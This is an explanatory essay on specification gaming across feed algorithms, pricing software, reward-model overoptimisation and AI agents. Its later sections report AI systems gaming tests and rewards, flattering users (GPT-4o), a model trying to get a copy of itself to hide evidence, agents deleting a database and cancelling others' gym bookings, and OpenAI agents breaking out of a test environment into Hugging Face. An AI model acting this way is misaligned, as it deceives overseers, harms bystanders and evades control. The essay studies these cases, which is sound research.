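The experiment shows that switching off the ranked feed for a few months does little to polarisation. It was precise enough to rule out effects larger than roughly 0.03 standard deviations, but even an effect that small could matter over time. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* compares it with a nationwide rise in polarisation of 1.1 standard deviations. The surveys took place, on average, about six weeks after the feed was switched off. If every six weeks of the ranked feed added 0.03 standard deviations, and the additions never faded, the feed could account for the entire rise in under five years. Nobody knows whether such effects accumulate, and the institute's summary mentions other reasons to doubt that social media contributed much.

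In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the parties or which one they supported.

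The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, which helps to explain the uneven result. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, while party loyalty may take much longer. One weakness is that the researchers did not randomly assign people's original feeds. The 24% who started on the chronological feed had turned down the default, so they may have been a different kind of user.

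In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) left X's ranking algorithm in place and changed only the position of hostile political posts. They recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 election and gave them a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democratic norms, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. They did not need the platform's help, as The Decoder noted when the study appeared in *Science*.

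One experiment pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a week, and participants saw 91% fewer than a control group. Their feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other experiment, participants saw more hostile posts and their feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-term growth in hostility between American parties. The effects are only just distinguishable from chance (the plausible range for the first is 0.2 to 4.1 degrees), and nobody measured how long they lasted. People reported less anger while scrolling the calmer feed, but a survey the day after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions.

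These findings can all be true because the researchers changed different things. A chronological feed removes the whole ranking algorithm. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts but increased political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of these changes may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues reduced only one kind of post, and by far more than a chronological feed would. Timing could matter too. If a feed changes people mainly when they start using it, an experiment that switches it off years later will show little effect.

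Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, and that moving them made no significant difference to how much people used X. This counts against the common view that platforms spread hostility because it attracts clicks. But political posts in general got more engagement than other posts, and about a third of them were hostile, so an algorithm that favoured politics would have spread hostility too. If that is what happened, X might be able to show less hostility without people using it much less.

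### Russell's claim about predictable users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a stronger claim in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks will learn to change what users want, making their clicks easier to predict. He thought people with extreme political views were more predictable, so the algorithm would push users towards extremes. It could do this without understanding politics, by repeating whatever had led to more clicks.

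Suppose a website shows a user ten posts a day. She clicks on five of them if they are mild and three if they are divisive, but after ten days of divisive posts her tastes change and she clicks on seven. Over 30 days, mild posts earn 150 clicks and divisive posts earn 170, with 30 in the first ten days and 140 afterwards. An algorithm that maximises clicks over the whole period will change her tastes if it discovers this pattern, while one that maximises only each day's clicks will show her mild posts throughout.

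Russell's mechanism therefore depends on how far ahead the recommender is optimising. In 2021 Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh trained a recommender on simulated users whose political views shifted with what they saw, and it learned to polarise them early to get more clicks later. Micah Carroll, Russell and two colleagues reported in 2022 that simulated recommenders could shift users' preferences in ways that made them more predictable, and proposed a penalty to prevent this. In both studies, the researchers had decided in advance how posts would change the simulated users. The simulations show that a recommender can find Russell's strategy if people respond as the researchers assumed, but they don't show that real people respond that way.

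It is also unclear how many real feeds have an objective that rewards changing users' tastes. The Twitter algorithm of 2023 predicted immediate engagement, so its training gave it no reward for changing someone's tastes over a month. But platforms also run trials of competing algorithms and keep the ones that bring users back. These trials could favour an algorithm that changes people, even if each version is trained only to predict immediate engagement. David Krueger and two colleagues found a similar effect in simulations in 2020, when they added an outer process that selected among learning programs.

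The closest evidence from a real platform comes from Gauthier and colleagues. After seven weeks, 11.7% of people who had switched to X's algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. So the algorithm changed what some people chose to see, but the study doesn't show that their clicks became easier to predict, or that the algorithm picked posts for that purpose. Opinions also moved to the right, rather than towards both extremes. Evidence from YouTube counts against Russell's story. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many sought them out.

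To test Russell's claim properly, a platform would have to give some users an algorithm that maximises long-term engagement and others one that maximises immediate engagement, then compare how much more predictable each group's clicks became. No platform appears to have published such a test. The claim remains plausible but has almost no direct support from systems in use.

### Software that learns to keep prices high

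Pricing algorithms also learn by trial and error. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put several in a simulated market, where each set the price of one seller's product using a simple method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table of the long-run profit it estimates for every possible price, given what all the sellers charged recently. It starts by trying prices at random, updates the table with the results, and gradually settles on the prices that have earned the most.

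In a competitive market, each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others, which drives prices down. The programs instead learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although they could not communicate. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually raised them again, which made the original cut unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues got the same result with sellers whose costs differed, with different numbers of sellers, and with several kinds of uncertainty.

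*Artificial Collusion* disputes that this would happen in practice. Q-learning needs so many rounds to reach high prices that a real firm would lose interest first. The simulations took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and a shop that changed its price every hour would need more than 11 years to get through the first 100,000. The simulations also assume that every competitor commits to the same algorithm.

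German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the software affected margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price. No public record shows which stations bought it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how stations set prices, such as changing them more often. About 30% of stations made several such changes within four weeks, mostly in mid-2017, and the researchers treated these stations as adopters.

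Assad and colleagues used adoption by a brand's head office as an instrument, which let them estimate the software's effect on margins from the part of station adoption that came from head office. Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a manager might buy software in response to changes in local competition that also affect margins. A head office's decision makes each of the brand's stations more likely to adopt, but should have little to do with local conditions at any one station. The method would fail if head offices changed something else at the same time, such as their general pricing policy.

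Among stations that adopted the pricing software, margins rose at those with local competitors but not at local monopolies. If the software had just been better at judging what drivers would pay, monopolies would have gained too. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 28%, according to the 2020 version of the paper by Assad and colleagues. That increase is in the margin, not the price, so a station with a margin of 8 cents a litre would add a little over 2 cents. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, concluded more cautiously that the software "may have softened competition". They could not inspect the software, so they don't know whether it had learned to punish price cuts as the simulated sellers did.

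### Whose aim counts

The stations' owners presumably bought the software to raise profits, and it seems to have done so at drivers' expense. The harm to drivers doesn't make this a specification failure, because the owners got what they wanted.

Harm from pricing software that weakens competition is hard to call a specification failure, because lawmakers did not choose the software's objective. The drivers need a regulator, because a better objective only helps an owner who dislikes what the software is doing. The argument for calling it a specification failure is that society lets firms pursue profit because competition usually turns it into low prices. Profit is then a proxy for the public good, as Braganza argued, and the proxy fails when software weakens competition. Laws against cartels give this argument some force, but it would also make every profitable activity that harms outsiders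 a specification failure, including ordinary pollution.

The pricing simulations still matter to the wider dispute because nobody programmed the software to punish price cuts. It learned to do so while searching for more profitable strategies. An owner might welcome this or be horrified that the company's software was behaving like a cartel, but knowing the software's objective would not have been enough to predict how it would pursue it.

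The care scheme was meant to save money as well as improve health, and total cost was a poor target for the health algorithm on both counts. The scheme works mainly by preventing emergencies, and the algorithm trained on avoidable costs was better at finding the patients who would incur those costs than the one trained on total cost.

Facebook's aim in 2018 is harder to establish. Zuckerberg spoke of well-being, but according to The Wall Street Journal the company was also worried that people were commenting and posting less. If it mainly wanted more activity, its scoring system may have worked as intended. An owner's response to learning of a harm is some evidence of what it wanted, though a firm may also act to avoid bad publicity. The health algorithm's maker began working on a new target with the researchers who had criticised the algorithm. Facebook eventually stopped rewarding posts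 for angry-face reactions, but the Journal reported that Zuckerberg had resisted other changes that might reduce engagement.

Some researchers want feeds to serve aims that neither the company nor its users chose. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) turns social scientists' measures of antidemocratic attitudes into an objective for ranking posts, and Piccardi and colleagues used a similar approach on X. Someone has to choose those measures, and users might choose different ones. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, the feed still included attacks on the opposing party.

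## Laboratory experiments on trained systems

Laboratory researchers write down both the objective they give a system and the aim they intend it to serve, so they can score the system on each. This avoids a problem with cases such as Facebook's feed in 2018, where outsiders cannot be certain what the company wanted. Researchers can also make a system more capable, or train it for longer, while keeping everything else the same, which hospital inspectors and crash investigators cannot do. Experiments can therefore test whether training produces specification gaming and whether more capable systems do more of it. However, researchers also invent the setting, so a result may not hold elsewhere.

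### A boat and a list

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They expected an agent with a high score to race well. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, hitting them repeatedly while crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

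By 2018 many such examples were scattered across several lists. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, merged these into a single list, introduced it in a post called *Specification gaming examples in AI*, and asked readers to send in any examples she had missed. She admitted that the category was "somewhat vague" and tried to include only clear hacks, not solutions that were just poor.

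The list proves that trained systems can game an objective. But like the incident databases, it can't show how often this happens, or whether better agents do it more.

### The over-optimisation curve

Developers had often noticed that a chatbot's answers got worse when they trained it too hard against a reward model, the program that predicts people's ratings. Finding out when the decline starts would require people to keep rating the answers, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the people with another program.

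The researchers took a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a trained network), and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold model" picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used these choices to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. Each was a proxy for the gold model, just as an ordinary reward model is a proxy for human judges. They then trained a chatbot to earn a high score from one of the proxies and scored its answers with the gold model, which was not used in that training.

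The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a higher reward, the researchers found that this curve fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, set at zero for the chatbot before training. The distance d measures how far training has moved the chatbot from its original behaviour, and is the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of drift that Kwa and colleagues also used. The researchers estimated α and β from the data. Roughly, α is how much the chatbot gains from the first steps of that movement, and β is how quickly that gain shrinks as d grows.

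Suppose, to take invented values, that α is 1 and β is 0.5, with natural logarithms.

| Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

The chatbot is best at a distance of d = 2.7. At d = 7.4 it is no better than before training, and beyond that it is worse. For any values of α and β, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

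Larger proxies had about the same α but a smaller β. In the example, halving β moves the peak from 2.7 to 20 and raises its height from 1.4 to 5.0, so a moderately better proxy can withstand much more optimisation. Proxies trained on more comparisons also did better, though with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than guessing. Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out this gap.

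A formula chosen because it fits the data is weak evidence on its own, but the researchers also tested one on new data. They studied a simpler method, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one, and chose a formula for it using data up to n = 1,000. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000 to check the formula's predictions, and it still fit the results. The formula for reinforcement learning is known to be wrong at the very start, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

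The fall in the gold score also helps identify the kind of Goodhart effect involved. If the proxy's errors were like the bell-curve errors in the hiring example, the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to the extremal variant. For instance, a reward model may learn from answers of ordinary length that longer is better, and training then pushes the chatbot to lengths where this is no longer true. Gao and colleagues had seen such overlong answers in other experiments.

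The researchers also tried a common safeguard, penalising the chatbot for drifting, but at any given distance the chatbot reached the same gold score as it did without the penalty. The penalty worked like stopping early, though the researchers suspected that this result depended on their settings. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels looks more promising. The researchers calculated that if developers do this in k rounds, with the chatbot covering an equal distance in each, the final gold score rises by βd log k. In the example, four rounds would raise the chatbot's gold score at a distance of 7.4 from zero to about 5.1. This resembles the remedy of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that regularly revising an objective can keep its optimiser useful. But the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and the researchers did not test it.

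"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that a more capable chatbot did not over-optimise more, though the comparison covered only two sizes. The chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion, because it was better to begin with. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

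The experiment is good evidence for one part of the claim that present and future failures share a mechanism, namely that searching for a higher score first serves the aim and then increasingly damages it. It is weaker evidence of how badly this affects real chatbots. The gold model is closely related to the proxies and may share mistakes with them that a person would not make. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what people approve of and what they want. In an earlier experiment with human judges, a robotic hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model can't expose a failure like that, because its scores are treated as the truth by definition. Gao and colleagues added that their curves might no longer hold once AI systems can manipulate the reward model, which the systems of 2022 were too weak to do. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*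 cites a later experiment in which the same rise and fall appeared in a method without a reward model, so the pattern is probably not specific to this set-up.

### The car that would not merge

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked more closely at capability. They wrote nine flawed objectives for an Atari game and simulations of highway traffic, a Covid epidemic and a diabetic patient's blood sugar. They then trained agents of different sizes on these objectives. The largest agents had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

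In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger agents kept the car stopped on the ramp. There were many more cars on the highway than on the ramp, so this raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

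For five of the nine objectives, more capable agents did worse at the intended aim. In four of those five, performance on the aim dropped suddenly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different strategy, so extending the trend from small agents would have given little warning. The researchers also tested automatic detectors that compare a new agent's actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector they reported did only slightly better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. Checking whether the objective correlated with the aim would not have helped much either, because in most cases the correlation was still strong even in the agents that gamed the objective.

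Some of the five failures are debatable. In the diabetes simulation, larger agents kept the patient safer by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had defined the aim as minimising a poor patient's costs. In the Covid simulation, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average. This counted as a failure because the aim included the political harm of acting before the public could see a threat, which the objective left out. Many health ministers would have accepted that harm. The merging car is a much clearer failure, since nobody wants that behaviour.

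The other four objectives were also flawed but did no harm. In the Atari game, the researchers rewarded agents for surviving without shooting. Larger agents flew better, so they also earned more points under the game's ordinary scoring. Since the researchers introduced every flaw deliberately, the study can't show how often designers write a bad objective by accident.

Pan and colleagues found that larger agents exploited some flaws much more, while Gao and colleagues found that a larger chatbot did not. These results may be compatible, because the larger traffic agents found a strategy that the smaller ones had missed, whereas the chatbots of 2022 drifted in similar ways whatever their size. If this explains the difference, capability matters most when it lets a system find a new strategy, and a smooth curve fitted to weaker systems won't predict when that will happen.

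### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, AI companies have trained many language models to reason at length before they answer. They typically use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the result. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested whether this training makes models game their instructions more.

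The researchers built eight settings, each with an unintended way to score well. In one, a sales assistant is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale, much as Wells Fargo's staff met their quotas by opening accounts customers didn't want. In another, the model has to complete a set of written tasks, but one of the files is blank, and the check looks only for an answer in the right format. A model games this setting if it invents an answer and doesn't mention the blank file. In two settings, the model gets a programming problem with one incorrect test, so only an incorrect program can pass every test. Another two settings use multiple-choice questions.

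The remaining two settings each include a comparison that makes the results easier to interpret. In one, a customer-service assistant is told to send every customer a link for rating its work. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for a rude customer than for a friendly one. In the other, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, and one message recommends a better email assistant. The researchers measured how much more often the assistant told the user to ignore this message than a similar one about a different product.

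Every leading model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. xAI's Grok 4 was the worst, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 were the best.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, one study compared four models before and after it, using versions their developers had released. The later version gamed tasks more often in every case, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a model that gamed 10% of tasks before the training would game between 13% and 27% afterwards. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in programming tasks and rose by 43% in the others. The smallest increase was in a model whose earlier version had already learned from examples of reasoning.

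This is the best evidence so far that an ordinary commercial training method increases specification gaming in tasks outside that training. But part of the increase may only reflect greater skill, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to have a chance to cheat. Without access to the companies' training data, the researchers also could not tell whether the models had been rewarded for similar cheating in training or whether reasoning training encourages gaming more generally.

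Giving a trained model more time to reason had a much weaker effect. All six models in this test gamed more at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with reasoning switched off as at any other setting.

Simple instructions helped a lot in some settings. When the researchers told models to skip any task they could not do, the rate of invented answers for the blank file fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. When they told the sales assistant not to record invalid sales, it almost stopped doing so. Part of the problem was therefore unclear instructions, and clearer ones fixed it. But the programming settings improved much less. The researchers also point out that they knew exactly which exploit to forbid, which a company using a model usually would not know.

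#### Does cheating spread?

A model that invents a summary of a blank file does limited damage, but some researchers worry more that a model rewarded for small cheats will learn to misbehave in worse ways. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Denison and colleagues as showing that rewarding certain hacks can lead to more harmful behaviour. They also cite a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that rewards a model can game can make it more likely to sabotage code and human oversight.

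Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* that the danger comes when developers fail to catch reward hacking during training. To test a remedy, they recorded the internal activity of an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, while it worked on programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. They found patterns that accompanied reward hacking, and adjusting the model's activity to counter these patterns made it cheat less. The same adjustment reduced cheating in tasks outside programming. This suggests that, in this model at least, different kinds of cheating have something in common inside the network, which would help to explain how one kind could lead to another. It also suggests that developers might be able to suppress several kinds at once.

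### Do newer models cheat less?

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison using text games such as Wordle. The researchers hid opportunities to cheat in a simulated set of files that each model could access, so software could automatically record when a model took one. Earlier tests relied on people, who are slow, or other language models, which make mistakes, to spot the cheating.

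The 12 models cheated in 17.2% of runs on average. The figures for some of them were:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% |
| o3 | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.5% |

OpenAI's o3 is the oldest of its models in this table. The later GPT-5-Codex cheated more, and GPT-5.4, which is later still, cheated least. Despite its low average, GPT-5.4 exploited a planted programming error in 28% of runs, though it never opened a file containing the answer. Roth and colleagues concluded that a model's behaviour with one type of exploit doesn't predict its behaviour with another. Small differences in the table mean little, because each model played each game in only five runs and the software counted any opening of the answer file as cheating, even if the model was only looking through the files.

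The models cheated more as the games got harder in most of the combinations the researchers tried. An explicit ban reduced cheating but didn't end it. The effect of difficulty is a reason to expect trouble as people give AI harder work, unless the models' skill keeps pace.

In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that a widely used measure of AI progress became unreliable for it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the estimate comes from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR normally counts a task as failed if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden method. Under that rule, METR (2026)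 put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40. Counting the cheating as success raised the figure to over 270 hours. Leaving out the tasks where the model had cheated gave 71 hours, but the range widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because some of the most informative tasks had been removed. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

This meets all the conditions for a specification failure. METR set an objective, the model raised its score on it, and the way it did so deprived METR of the information it wanted. The harm was modest, since METR noticed the cheating and concluded from other evidence that the model was not far beyond its rivals. The case is valuable because METR designed the tasks to measure skill, not to tempt a model into cheating.

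METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR added that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. Together with the results of Roth and colleagues, this finding rules out steady improvement in OpenAI's models, but it doesn't establish a steady decline, because the two tests measure different things.

A fall in detected cheating would not necessarily be good news. METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because a developer that catches this much would probably catch something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. The concern is reasonable, but it comes close to treating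 both more and less cheating as bad signs. METR proposes that someone with access to the company's training and monitoring systems check whether a drop in cheating came from better training or better concealment, which an outside test before release can't do. METR's own report also depended partly on the company, because OpenAI had the right to review and approve it, though METR said it changed no conclusions as a result.

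### Washoe, Nim and the scheming papers

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers thought they were teaching apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had similar hopes for a chimpanzee named Nim. He recorded their sessions, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

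In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see the same mistakes in research on AI scheming, which they define as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that takes such risks seriously. They complain that the research relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in language better suited to people than to software.

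OpenAI's GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker online and lied to him to get past a test that keeps out robots, but few people who repeat the story mention that a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing. In a better-known type of experiment, a model has orders to pursue a goal at all costs and then learns that someone plans to stop it. Summerfield and colleagues object that such a model has received conflicting instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better might waver in the same way, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity. In one experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the researchers had written the scenario so that it had no other way to reach its goal. The result shows that the model can produce blackmail, but it is very little evidence of how often the model would do so in an ordinary office.

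These criticisms weaken the experiments on specification gaming much less. Gao and colleagues compared two scores, and Pan and colleagues measured journey times, so neither group had to guess what a system intended. The customer-service and email settings have the controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. The multiple-choice settings are more open to these criticisms. In one of them, the researchers tell the model that a particular wrong answer will earn the most points, and a model that gives this answer may have taken the remark as an instruction.

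Summerfield and colleagues accept that models trained on incomplete rewards tend to go wrong, and they cite this as a reason to think scheming is possible. But they doubt that anyone has shown a current model hiding a goal of its own. This is an important gap in any argument from laboratory results to Bostrom's paperclip machine, which is dangerous because it resists correction. A sales assistant that invents a sale has gamed its quota, but it hasn't tried to stop the company from changing the quota. The evidence that models resist correction is much weaker than the evidence that they game their rewards.

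### How far the results travel

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including reward hacking, strategic deception, self-preservation and a system's ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold in real use.

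They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade means that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious flaws. It doesn't mean that the risk is small. No study earned a high grade for external validity. The two studies of reward hacking found that it could grow from simple gaming into tampering with the reward itself, but this was rare, and nobody had confirmed that it happens under natural conditions. The evidence on whether models can copy themselves was contradictory. The best study of situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise that it is an AI and that it is being tested, found evidence against models having it.

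The six researchers found the evidence weak even though they chose studies partly for how influential the studies were, which favours striking results. They were not a group of sceptics, since three of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which matters more for reward hacking than for most of the other properties. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in a METR test that nobody had designed to provoke cheating. That result partly supplies the natural conditions that the earlier studies lacked, although the model may behave differently in ordinary work than in a test. The newer experiments add much less to the evidence on loss of control as a whole, because cheating on a coding task falls far short of escaping human control.

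Uuk and colleagues argue that the artificiality of the tests is not a reason to dismiss the risk, because a realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour may be irresponsible to run. To find out whether an AI system can spread across the internet and survive attempts to remove it, researchers would have to release one and try to remove it. Even tests with barriers can go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of one and into the AI company Hugging Face. On this view, the evidence may stay weak until it is too late to be useful.

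The reply fairly explains why strong evidence might be missing even if the danger is real, but it can't raise anyone's estimate of the risk, because strong evidence would also be missing if there were no danger. It also doesn't excuse every gap in the evidence. Researchers can't responsibly release a system to see whether it survives, but an AI company could safely count how often its coding assistant fakes a passing test in customers' everyday work, and publish the figure.

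## Language models and AI agents in use

Without such counts, the evidence about AI in everyday use consists of incidents that companies disclosed, users complained about or victims traced. Some of the incidents in 2025 and 2026 involved products on sale to the public, and others involved AI that a company's own staff were using for their work. The rest happened while a company was training or testing a model, sometimes with safeguards deliberately switched off. A failure in a test is weaker evidence of what customers face, though several tests harmed people who had no part in them.

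### The update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model agreed with people far too readily. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

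OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal was informative, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

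An invented example shows how that can happen. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal has become less accurate. Braganza recommended using several proxies to guard against the failure of any one, but the company already had several and made the mixture worse by adding another.

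OpenAI then made a similar mistake in deciding to release the update. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured flattery. The company went ahead because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

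The four questions have good answers in this case, though the evidence is weakest on the cause. OpenAI had chosen the reward signals before the harm, and the trial suggests that users' approval went up. The company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged flattery, so the intended aim is documented. But OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Because OpenAI withdrew all the changes together, outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up button. Facebook, by contrast, changed a single number when it stopped rewarding the angry face. OpenAI also gave no figures for how many people the flattery harmed, or how badly.

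The flattery is still the clearest specification failure in a widely used AI product, and the company reversed it within days. This is fair evidence for the view that people will catch such failures in time, but flattery is easy to notice once millions of people are receiving it.

### Agents working for customers

Schneier and Raghavan open their essay with two incidents from ordinary use. In April 2026, an agent doing a routine task at a company ran into a problem and, while trying to solve it, deleted the company's database and all its backups. In another incident, reported in August, an agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

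The gym agent's objective was to get its user a place in the class, and it did so by removing other members. If the user would have been horrified by this, it is a typical specification failure. If the user was delighted, the agent did what its user wanted, though the other members were harmed just the same. There was probably also a containment failure, since the gym's booking system presumably wasn't meant to let one member's agent cancel another member's place.

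The deleted database is harder to classify, because Schneier and Raghavan write that the AI completed its task in each case but don't explain how deleting the database would have helped. If it didn't help, the agent malfunctioned, and the company had given it far more access than a routine task should need. Because the essay describes each incident in a sentence and doesn't report the agents' instructions, these cases are more useful as illustrations than as evidence.

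The essay's larger argument is that people who give an agent a task cannot list in advance everything they don't want it to do. King Midas had the same problem when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Human listeners normally fill in the unstated limits, but Schneier and Raghavan doubt that AI can yet do this reliably. They also complain that companies may report how often an agent completes its tasks without measuring how it does so. They propose a measure, the "genie coefficient", of how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. If companies applied it to customers' everyday work, it would supply much of the missing evidence.

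### Hugging Face, July 2026

Their third case was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. It is much better documented than the other two because OpenAI let outside investigators read the agents' records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

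From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives the agent a program with a known weakness, which it must use to break in and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI switched off safeguards that would normally block such work. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not intended for release. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI had trained this model to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

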